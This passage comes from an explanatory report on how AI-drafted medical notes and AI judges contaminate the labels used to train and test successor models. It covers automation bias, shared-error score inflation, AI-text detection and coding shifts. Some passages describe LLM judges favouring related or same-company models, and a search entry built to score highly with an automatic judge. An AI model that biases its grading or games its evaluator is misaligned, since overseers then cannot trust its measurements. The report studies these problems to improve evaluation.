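| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the overall harm, since a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong in 30% of cases. But people may be less vigilant when a system is nearly always right.

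People also followed bad AI advice in larger studies. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of its advice did not significantly reduce this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The paper adds that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

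Some mistakes are easy to spot once someone reads the sentence. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report that an AI scribe in Amsterdam turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and another drug, nebivolol, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. They warn that doctors can overlook even such mistakes because they don't expect them. As specialists, they were used to skimming junior doctors' notes before signing, and found this habit unsafe with AI drafts.

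A reviewer is more likely to miss a plausible mistake. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The AI scribe wrongly inferred that she was vegetarian. A reader who hadn't heard the conversation would see nothing wrong with such a note, and a developer could easily use it to label the patient's diet.

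Careful checking also takes time, and hospitals buy scribes to save time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Kuhn cites a study of 332 primary care doctors whose average time per note fell from 5.11 to 4.16 minutes as half of them began using a scribe. The settings differ, but the later clinic average for a whole note was shorter than the simulation average for editing alone. Andrews worries that clinics will expect doctors to see more patients because they have scribes, which would leave less time for review.

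### Why more accurate labels can produce a worse model

Even if signed AI drafts contain fewer errors than doctors' own notes, a successor model can learn more from the doctors' notes, because random errors mislead it less than systematic ones. In an example with invented figures, doctors who work alone mislabel 20% of patients at random. An AI scribe mislabels every patient with an unusual form of the disease, who make up 5% of the total, and labels everyone else correctly. The reviewing doctors correct 30% of the scribe's mistakes. The signed drafts are then 96.5% accurate, compared with 80% for the doctors' own labels.

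But a model that learns the most common answer for each kind of patient makes fewer mistakes if it trains on the doctors' labels. Even if the data includes only 25 patients with the unusual form, the chance that the doctors mislabeled most of them is about 1 in 2,700. In the AI-drafted records, 70% of the labels for these patients are wrong, so the model learns the wrong answer for all of them.

In this example, review works only if doctors correct more than half of the errors of a given kind. Below that, the mistake remains the most common label, and the successor learns it. In the experiment with patient messages, only 25% to 35% of the doctors adequately addressed the errors, which would not be enough. A model that estimates probabilities would retain some information from the corrected labels, but it would still assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

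Real scribes repeat certain mistakes. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, one product's notes for 22 of 141 consultations left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. This happened with both note templates they tried, which suggests a fault in the product's design. A program that extracts diagnoses would find none in those notes. The other two products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations in which none took place.

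A doctor may well notice a missing diagnosis. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, where a diagnosis normally appears. An invented examination finding may get less attention, especially a normal one.

Combining notes from several products would help if each product made different mistakes, since the correct label could then outnumber any one product's error. Fox and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven broad types and found that nine occurred with more than one product in the same consultation. The exact mistakes could still differ within a type, so combining products could still help.

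Doctors also make some systematic errors, because they share training and templates and copy each other's notes. If doctors share a bias on a label and the scribe does not, the AI-drafted records could produce the better model. Whether signed drafts are good enough therefore depends on the label, and an overall score for note quality can't settle it.

In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) propose that researchers track errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later notes, referrals, registries and AI summaries. Such a study could measure how often doctors correct each kind of error and whether the errors they miss become labels.

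## How far contaminated test labels distort measured accuracy

When test labels come from AI-drafted records, the test partly measures whether a new model agrees with the one that wrote the drafts. The score may be too high or too low, depending on which model is tested.

### How the worse program can win

Suppose a hospital tests two programs that decide whether a patient has pneumonia. Its current program is right for 80% of patients, and a rival is right for 90%. The current program also drafts the hospital's notes, so half of the test labels are copies of its drafts, while the other half are true.

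The current program scores 100% on the copied labels, because they are its own outputs, and 80% on the true labels, so its overall score is 90%. The rival scores 90% on the true labels. There are only two possible answers, so the rival matches a copied label when both programs are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens 72% and 2% of the time. The rival therefore scores 74% on the copied labels and 82% overall, so the hospital would keep the worse program.

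| Share of labels copied from the current program | Current program (80% right) | Rival (90% right) | Perfect program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 84% | 87% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 74% | 80% |

When the copied share is 20%, the rival still wins, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to about 3. Once the share passes about 28%, the current program scores higher than the rival. At 50%, a program that never makes a mistake only ties with the current one.

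Upgrades are also hard to judge. Suppose the vendor's next version fixes half of the current program's errors and adds no new ones. It is right for 90% of patients and scores 90%, the same as the current version, so the hospital would see no improvement. It also scores 8 points more than the equally accurate rival, because the copied labels contain the same errors it still makes. This gap is the effect of shared error, a mistake made by both the model under test and the source of its test labels.

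Doctors correct some drafts before signing them. In this example, they would have to correct more than 44% of the wrong drafts for the rival to score higher again. That is a higher rate than doctors achieved in the experiment with planted errors in patient messages.

### Why a random split can't reveal the problem

Developers commonly hold back a random part of their records, perhaps a fifth, for testing. This can expose a model that has memorised its training records without learning a general rule, but it can't expose a mistake that runs through all the records, because a random split spreads the mistake evenly between the training set and the test set. Using a larger test set or repeating the split many times only makes the misleading score more precise.

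Random errors in test labels can instead make a model look less accurate than it is. In the earlier example with invented figures, a model trained on the doctors' own labels learned the right answer for every patient, even though a fifth of those labels were wrong at random. It would score only 80% on a test set labeled the same way.

The model trained on the signed AI drafts gets the 5% of patients with the unusual form of the disease wrong, so its true accuracy is 95%. It would score 98.5% against the test labels, because most of the labels for those patients contain the same mistake. A developer who compared this score with the other model's would choose the worse model.

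Splitting the records by date or by hospital can reduce the distortion if the test records come from before the AI scribe arrived or from a hospital without one. But the patients, treatments and coding rules may also differ, so a low score could have several causes. A second hospital may also turn out to use the same scribe. To measure how far a score is off, a developer needs independent human labels for at least some of the cases.

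### Labels from people who saw the model's answers

The labels in the worked example are exact copies, but the distortion could be much smaller when people choose the labels themselves after seeing a suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this distortion in an experiment with 410 people recruited online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most participants worked on a set of 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, choosing from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" as a reason to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it.

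Each person worked under one of these conditions:

- no suggestions
- a list of labels suggested by GPT-4, printed under the quote
- the same list, with a note that it came from AI
- the suggested labels already highlighted on the form

The researchers repeated the second condition with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 model and with 200 quotes from a similar project in Boston.

GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. People without them spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, and people with them spent 66 to 79 seconds, though part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions felt more confident in their answers than people without them, but did not do significantly better or worse on simple questions that checked whether they understood the task.

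But their labels changed a great deal. The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested when working without assistance, and 81% to 87% with assistance, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The number of quotes labelled as showing a vaccination decision based on data rose from 4 to 19.

The models looked far more accurate when they were scored against labels from people who had seen their suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. For one label, about trust in community organisations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

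Developers often trust labels more when several annotators agree, but that check would have missed the problem here because agreement went up. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked unassisted and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that raters can agree perfectly and still share a misconception, for example by counting only raised hands as a sign that pupils are engaged. Five people who have all seen the same suggestion can easily agree on the same mistake.

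The assisted labels might also be better. Deciding what motivates a speaker takes interpretation, and the unassisted annotators, who weren't required to have any expertise, agreed only weakly or moderately with one another. With 20 labels to consider per quote, a suggestion could remind people of one they had overlooked. If so, the score of 0.47 was too low, and part of the rise to 0.79 is a correction. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to check this against.

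Better labels probably don't explain the whole rise, though. Llama's labels had an F1 score of only 0.62 against GPT-4's, so the two models often made different suggestions. Yet each model scored 0.79 against the labels of the people it had assisted. Where the two groups labelled a quote differently, at most one of them can be right. Even if both sets of assisted labels are good enough for training, neither gives a fair comparison of GPT-4 with Llama, because each set favours the model that helped produce it.

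The size of the increase may not carry over to hospitals. Schroeder and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous task, and a label such as "broken wrist" leaves less room for interpretation. They also note that specialists may be harder to sway than online workers, but the mammogram experiment showed that expertise protects only partly.

### One knee X-ray study, two sets of labels

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two reference standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with help from an image classifier, with four weeks between the sessions. The classifier was trained on labels from a public image repository, which also supplied the first reference standard. No AI had written those labels, but the classifier could still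 have learned their mistakes, and the first standard would then have counted those mistakes as correct.

The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the repository's labels. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing the old labels or the classifier's answers. They graded 23 of the 50 images as borderline. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the classifier's help, and the effect was not significant in the main analysis.

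Much of the shrinkage in the students' benefit came from leaving out the 23 borderline images, so the results don't support the conclusion that the students had looked better only because the classifier and the repository made the same mistakes. Seeing the classifier's answer had raised the students' score against the old labels by 7.7 percentage points on the borderline images, compared with 2.5 points on the rest. On the 27 clear images, the benefit was small and about the same under the old and new labels. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the borderline ones as healthy, the benefit almost vanished. It was also not significant when they counted them as arthritic.

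So the classifier helped mainly by steering students towards the repository's answer on images the experts found hard to classify. This looks like better diagnosis when answers are scored only against the repository's labels.

On two images, the repository and the classifier both missed arthritis that the new panel found. Students accepted the classifier's answer 51 times on these images, and each of those decisions was scored as correct against the old labels. But on three other images, the classifier found arthritis that the repository had missed, and 101 correct decisions were scored as mistakes against those labels. Baltay and colleagues conclude that their data do not show a shared tendency of the classifier and the repository to miss disease.

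The new standard wasn't clearly better than the old one either. Before the three experts discussed their differences, their agreement was only 0.181 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tended to give higher grades than the repository, which may reflect a stricter reading of the same images. The study is good evidence that a measured benefit can depend on who supplied the labels and how researchers treat doubtful cases, but it is weak evidence about AI-drafted records or doctors.

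### When a model grades its relatives

Developers also use language models to grade other models' output, which removes the human label. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a bias that arises when the grading model is related to the one that wrote the training data. A vendor could introduce this bias by training a new AI scribe on notes drafted by an older one, then using the older scribe's model to grade the new scribe's notes.

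The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a smaller model, on each set of answers. The three large models then acted as judges, choosing the better of two answers from these student models. To measure the judges' bias toward their own students, the team compared each student's win rate when its own teacher was the judge with its average win rate under both teachers. If each of two students wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other's, its average is 50%, and the leakage score is 20% because 60 is 20% higher than 50.

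The score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A second small model, Qwen 2.5, gave the same pattern. The bias therefore varies between judges, and both large scores in this experiment involved Gemini.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
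|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Model from an earlier series of the same family | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of machine-written answers in the training data, and the researchers found no share below which it disappeared.

Part of the bias comes from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Bias was smallest on mathematical questions with one definite answer and larger on writing tasks. Leakage is therefore probably a greater risk when a model grades whole clinical notes than when it checks a diagnosis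 code.

Those judges are from 2024, but newer ones also disagree with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge the same 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They compared each model's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from the human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

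Only some of the judges favoured their own company's systems more than human voters did. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own company's systems lower than the voters did, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own maker, OpenAI. Arena (2026), which runs the website, reports that models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), suggests that many such findings are weaker than they seem, because only 51% of the findings they checked were still significant after they corrected for a baseline.

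Many developers check a judge's conclusion with a second judge from another company. In Han and Kim's study, this helped only by filtering out one poor judge's wrong conclusions. The two judges closest to the human voters gained nothing from checking each other, because one reached a single wrong conclusion and the other reached it too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, likewise finds that agreement among models is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

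Han and Kim also looked at comparisons in which three judges from different companies each picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could careless votes, since each comparison had only one voter. When the researchers combined many votes to compare whole systems, those three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. The judges may therefore share fewer errors than the 15.8% figure suggests.

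### The dispute over search results

Researchers who test search engines have argued for years about whether a model's labels can replace human ones. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation supported by the US standards agency NIST, human assessors judge how relevant the passages returned by each system are to the query, and their judgements are the reference standard for ranking the systems. In the 2024 round, a team led by Shivani Upadhyay compared these judgements with those from UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model do the same task. Rankings of 75 systems based on the two sets of judgements had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and the team concluded that UMBRELA could replace the human assessors for this purpose.

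Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the figure but reject the conclusion. They point out that some systems were so poor that any test would have ranked them near the bottom, which raises the correlation. Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in roughly a quarter of all pairs. Researchers who want to show progress need a test that ranks these top systems correctly.

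One entry in the 2024 round was built to exploit automatic judging. Its designers collected passages from 15 preliminary searches, used GPT-4o to judge them much as an automatic evaluator would, and ranked them by those judgements. The entry came fifth when scored by UMBRELA and 28th when scored by the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to sort its results before submitting them. Sorting this way improved the results by human standards, so honest developers would have good reason to do it, but it made UMBRELA unreliable as a test. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where 7 of the 10 possible pairs came out in the opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. The assessors had judged only 27 queries, so the order of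 the top five is uncertain, but the inflated scores are much harder to explain by chance.

Search systems can benefit without copying the judge so directly. Clarke and Dietz report that *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model judges clearly favour systems that use language models to rank their results.

More recent results still support automatic judging for rough comparisons. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, combined the judgements of several newer models. Averaged over 22 queries, the models' scores again ranked the systems much as human assessors did, but they matched less closely on individual queries. In a separate task, labelling single passages, the best entries scored only 0.30 to 0.34 for agreement with the assessors.

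The distortion also depends on how accuracy is measured. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that a model's labels were good enough for measures of how near the top a system places relevant documents, but inadequate for measures that count the relevant documents in the first ten results. The model also tended to rate documents as more relevant than people did.

These findings are compatible with Clarke and Dietz's simulation. A model's errors on single passages can largely cancel out when averaged over many queries, if they don't favour particular systems. They stop cancelling out when a system has the judge built into it. A successor model trained on AI-drafted notes is closer to the second case, because it learned from the same source that supplies its test labels. Hospitals also need correct labels for individual patients, where models and people agree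 least.

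## Whether AI-written entries can be identified afterwards

If developers could identify the AI-drafted records in an archive, they could exclude those records from their training and test sets. When nobody marked the entries at the time of writing, developers can use only the text, codes and dates. These can be enough to estimate how much of a collection AI wrote, because errors about individual entries partly cancel out. Deciding whether AI wrote a particular note is much harder, and cleaning a dataset requires that decision for every note.

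### Estimating the share of a collection

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a method that several later studies use or adapt. They applied it to peer reviews of AI research papers. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model review papers too. For each adjective, they counted the share of sentences that contained it in each set. From these frequencies they calculated how probable any sentence x is if a person wrote it, P(x), and if AI wrote it, Q(x). If AI wrote a share a of the sentences in a new collection, the whole collection follows the mixture

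(1 − a)P + aQ

The estimate of a is the value that makes the observed sentences most probable. This value maximises the sum of log[(1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)] over all sentences x.

Suppose the calculation uses only the word "notably", which appears in 2% of the sentences doctors write and 12% of those an AI scribe writes. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in an archive, the AI-written share of the archive is 20%, because 80% of 2 plus 20% of 12 is 4. The full method uses all the adjectives together.

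Liang and colleagues tested their method for estimating the share of AI-written reviews on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for the conference whose earlier reviews they had used to build the method, and within 2.4 points for others. The best alternative, which classified texts one by one and counted the results, was off by up to 6.2 points for the first conference and 11.2 for the others. For one large conference, the estimated share rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% afterwards.

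Using ChatGPT only to fix grammar barely changed the estimated share of AI-written text. But when a model expanded a reviewer's own outline into full sentences, the method counted the result as AI-written. Similarly, a doctor may state a diagnosis aloud and leave the wording to an AI scribe. The diagnosis is still the doctor's judgement, so a high estimate doesn't mean that an equally high share of the labels is contaminated.

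In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to records closer to those of a support desk: 687,241 complaints that American consumers made about financial companies. The estimated AI share rose from a false-positive level of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023, then only to 17.7% a year later. Adoption may have slowed, or newer models may write in ways that the method misses.

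### Where the estimates go wrong

An estimate's accuracy depends on its two reference sets, and the AI-written set, Q, is hard to get right because nobody knows exactly which models and instructions people used. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two teams that estimated the AI share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, one at 35% and the other at 18%.

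A hospital that has kept its AI scribe's drafts has a better starting point, but doctors edit drafts before signing them. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* reports that editing reduced the number of everyday health terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29% across 35,439 notes. Suppose "notably" appears in 2% of human-written sentences and 12% of sentences in AI drafts, and editing lowers the 12% to 7%. If the word appears in 4% of an archive's sentences, then 40% of the archive is AI-drafted. A hospital that used the 12% rate from unedited drafts would estimate 20%, half the true share.

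P can also be wrong, because people write differently. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the mixture method to scientific papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. With a single human baseline for all countries and fields, the estimated AI share was below 1% in mathematics but 17% in economics and management. Separate baselines for 234 combinations of country and field cut the variation between groups by about two-thirds, but false positives still averaged 4% to 5%. A hospital would probably need separate baselines for its specialties, since psychiatrists' notes differ from surgeons' even when neither group uses a scribe.

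Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem with Q by not estimating it at all. They measure how often a word appeared in papers from 2018 to 2022 and extend the trend to predict its frequency without AI, p. If a share q of papers now contains the word, the share written with AI help must be at least

(q − p) / (1 − p)

This estimate of the share of AI-assisted papers is a minimum because it assumes that every such paper contains the word being counted. For example, "these" was expected in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%, so at least 25% involved AI. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a large set raises the minimum, since nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one.

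By this method, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance by the end of 2025, compared with 32% of random 255-word passages from the methods sections. The figures differ partly because a whole paper offers more places to use AI, so an "AI share" means little unless the unit is stated. A hospital that measures the share of notes with at least one AI-written sentence will get a much higher figure than one that measures the share of sentences written by AI.

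The approach still depends on knowing how people would write without AI, and the old trend becomes a less reliable guide to this each year. People may pick up words that models use often, or avoid them so they don't seem to have used AI.

### Tests on single documents

Detectors can be very accurate in published tests. In *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracted the facts from medical reports in English and French, and Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote new reports from those facts. A classifier trained on both versions identified the source of 98% of the reports in its test set. Nine physicians and trainees were correct only 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that hospitals need automated tools to track which reports AI wrote.

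However, the test was easier than the task a hospital faces, because all the AI reports came from one known model and nobody had edited them. But the human texts were mostly published case reports, which are more polished than ordinary hospital notes. The researchers think this polish made detection harder for people, and they say tests on real notes are still needed.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, tested detectors on real hospital notes paired with versions written by four models. They set each detector to flag at most one in 1,000 human-written notes. Binoculars, an existing detector, compares how two language models respond to a text. DivScore, the team's own detector, also compares two models, but one of them has had extra training on AI-written medical and legal answers. The table shows the share of AI-written notes each detector flagged.

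| Model that wrote the notes | Binoculars | DivScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 90.4% |
| o3-mini | 14.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3% | 98.8% |

Binoculars was nearly perfect at detecting notes from DeepSeek-V3, but a hospital that tested it only on those notes would overestimate how well it detects notes from other models. DivScore did well with all four models until another program altered the notes. It then found only 12.8% of GPT-4o's notes after paraphrasing and 43.4% after individual words were replaced. Doctors don't edit in quite this way, but the result shows how much detection can depend on exact wording.

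Detectors can also learn to recognize formatting instead of authorship. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents used to test detectors. In some, the human texts still had the line breaks of the original PDFs, while the AI texts were single blocks. Changing only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions. Hospital notes could easily have the same flaw, since some doctors paste an AI scribe's text from a separate app while others type directly into the record. A detector trained on such notes might fail once the hospital exports them to a research database that formats every note alike.

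People are not a reliable substitute for detection tools. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged texts that ranged from fully human to fully AI-written, and were right 19% of the time. Of 30 texts written entirely by people, they judged 12 to be a mixture of human and AI writing and 13 to be AI-written.

### What remains after filtering

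Even a good detector may miss many AI-written notes if there were many to begin with. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written notes and 5% of human-written ones, and a hospital keeps every note it doesn't flag. If 500 of 1,000 notes are AI-written, the hospital keeps 50 AI-written notes and 475 human-written ones, so 9.5% of the kept notes are AI-written. If 800 are AI-written, it keeps 80 AI-written notes and 190 human-written ones, and the share rises to about 30%.

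| AI-written share before filtering | AI-written notes missed, per 1,000 notes | Human-written notes kept | AI-written share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 475 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 190 | 29.6% |
| 90% | 90 | 95 | 48.6% |

Filtering can still be worthwhile. In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, the error that more data can't remove grows with the square of the synthetic share, so cutting that share from 50% to 9.5% would eliminate about 96% of that error. But a detector that caught only 12.8% of the AI-written notes, as DivScore did after paraphrasing, would reduce the share only from 50% to about 47%.

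These calculations treat the missed notes as a random sample, but they probably aren't one. A detector will probably miss the notes that doctors edited most, and those may also be the ones whose errors the doctors corrected. If so, the missed notes would do less harm than the same number of randomly chosen AI-written notes. False alarms could do more damage, because if they fall mostly on doctors whose natural style resembles AI writing, filtering removes those doctors' patients from the dataset. A clinic for a rare disease may have only one or two doctors, so the dataset could lose many or all of its patients.

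### Edited drafts, templates and codes

Edited AI-written notes are hard to classify because the signed version often combines the model's writing with the clinician's. In the study of clinicians' edits, 28 of 207 clinicians cut an average of 133 everyday terms from each section of the draft, while four changed no terms. Neither label of a yes-or-no classifier fits the heavily edited notes well. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, face the same problem with summaries of Japanese research grants. Their classifier was 99.7% accurate on texts written entirely by a person or a model, and it flagged about 20% of the summaries from 2026. But they acknowledge that people are more likely to use part of a model's output than all of it, and the accuracy test included no mixed texts.

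Templates can also hide authorship. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI in complaints that people without lawyers filed in American federal courts. After subtracting the false-alarm rate for older complaints, the study estimated that 13.9% of freely written complaints from the ChatGPT era showed strong signs of AI. It analysed complaints on standard court forms separately because the form's wording can hide those signs. Hospital notes are similarly full of stock phrases, such as "lungs clear on both sides", which a doctor can insert with one click and a scribe can copy from the same template.

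AI-written entries are harder to identify when they are short. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) finds that single sentences are much harder to classify than paragraphs, and a closed support ticket may contain only one sentence.

A bare code has no writing style. J18.9, the code for pneumonia of unspecified cause, is the same five characters whether a doctor, a clerk or a program chose it. The same is true of a police offence category. Anchored labels can't be identified by style either.

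### Keeping only the older records

A date cut-off avoids all these difficulties by keeping only records from before AI tools arrived. Rouhizadeh and colleagues excluded French case reports published after 2022 for this reason. Liu and colleagues likewise chose a hospital database that predates language models, which they considered an uncontaminated baseline for their experiments with inserted diagnoses. They acknowledge, however, that such records don't contain the mix of human and AI text that hospitals have now.

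The right cutoff date for AI-written entries may be earlier than the day a hospital installed its AI scribe, because doctors could already paste in text from a public chatbot. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and AI-written consumer complaints began to surge three to four months later. Even records from before then may reflect older kinds of AI, such as the warning system that St. Michael's Hospital has used since 2020.

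A cut-off can also discard a lot of human writing. At the health system that equipped all its clinicians, only a fifth of new notes include scribed text, so dropping every new note would discard about four human-written notes for each AI-drafted one. At that rate, the imperfect detector from the example does fairly well, and 2.6% of the notes it keeps are AI-written. Where scribes draft nearly every note, the detector does badly, but a cut-off discards few human-written notes.

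The larger drawback is that the cases become outdated. A test set that ends in 2022 can't be used to measure how well a model handles a treatment introduced in 2025. A cut-off is therefore safer for training on stable findings than for testing a model that doctors will use today. Old records are also the natural source of P for the mixture method, which can estimate how much AI text the newer records contain.

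### When diagnosis codes shift

A sudden change in how often a code appears can show that something has altered the labels, even though it is impossible to tell from a single code who chose it. Several recent studies report such changes after AI scribes came into use, but they disagree about the cause.

The most careful comparison is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, which covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It measures work in relative value units, which American insurers use to set payments. Physicians who adopted an AI scribe gained 0.04 units per visit and 1.81 per week relative to those who didn't, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Insurers rejected the same proportion of claims from both groups. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers'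 standards, but an accepted claim doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. The lead author, Jay Holmgren, says it is still unclear whether the physicians provided more services or coded them differently. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe.

Other reports show larger changes but rely on weaker comparisons. At Riverside Health in Virginia, clinicians with an AI scribe recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments for sicker patients, according to Digital Health Insights. The research company Trilliant Health studied billing at six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. The share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. Part of that rise may be unrelated to AI, because the data run from 2018 to 2024, and in 2021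 new rules for office visits based the billing level on the difficulty of the doctor's decisions or the time spent.

More complete coding and overcoding can produce the same rate. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and doctors used to code it in 40% of them, so 4% of all patients had the code. If an AI scribe helps doctors code 70% of them, the rate rises to 7% and every new code is correct. The rate also rises to 7% if the scribe instead adds the code for another 3% of all patients, none of whom have the condition. To tell which has happened, researchers need evidence that the scribe didn't write, such as blood tests or treatments.

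The insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield compared diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth with blood transfusions. HLTH (2026) reports that the diagnosis tripled between 2022 and 2025 at the hospitals where coding grew fastest, while transfusions stayed almost flat. Better recording of mild cases could explain this, because mild anaemia doesn't require a transfusion. But when one of the insurer's plans audited a major hospital system, fewer than 20% of the coded cases met the clinical criteria. A model trained on those codes would learn mostly from patients who did not have the condition.

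This is the strongest evidence of overcoding, but it gives little indication of how common the problem is. The insurer inferred AI adoption from rapid growth in coding instead of measuring which hospitals used AI, and the audited system was an outlier. Insurers also have a financial interest in finding overcoding. Hospitals have the opposite interest, and the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the shift to revised coding rules and says that AI makes coding more precise. Vendors may add to the pressure. *Policy brief* quotes one that advertises that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance".

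Each explanation is probably right for some codes, and both cause problems for a developer. Even when every additional code is correct, a model trained on the old records will predict the code for 4% of patients, and a test on the new records will penalize the model for missing cases that doctors never used to record.

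## Recording who wrote what at the time of writing

A drafting program can save an exact copy of its output before a doctor or police officer edits it. If institutions kept that copy with the finished record, developers wouldn't have to guess from style or dates which entries began as machine output. Provenance is stored information about who or what produced an entry, when, and how it changed. Togunwa and Platt list the lack of labelling among the weaknesses that hold back the safe use of AI scribes, and call for labelling standards that work with any vendor's model.

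Existing standards and laws mostly record whether AI was involved. That information is of limited use in a hospital where AI scribes draft nearly every note, because nearly every note would carry the same mark. A developer also needs to know who made the judgement.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever. An AI scribe drafts a note with the diagnosis "pneumonia" and suggests the code J18.9. The doctor changes the wording to "likely pneumonia", accepts the code and signs. A full provenance record for this case would contain the following.

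| Information | Entry for this patient | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The scribe's name and release number | Find every label from a version that turns out to be faulty |
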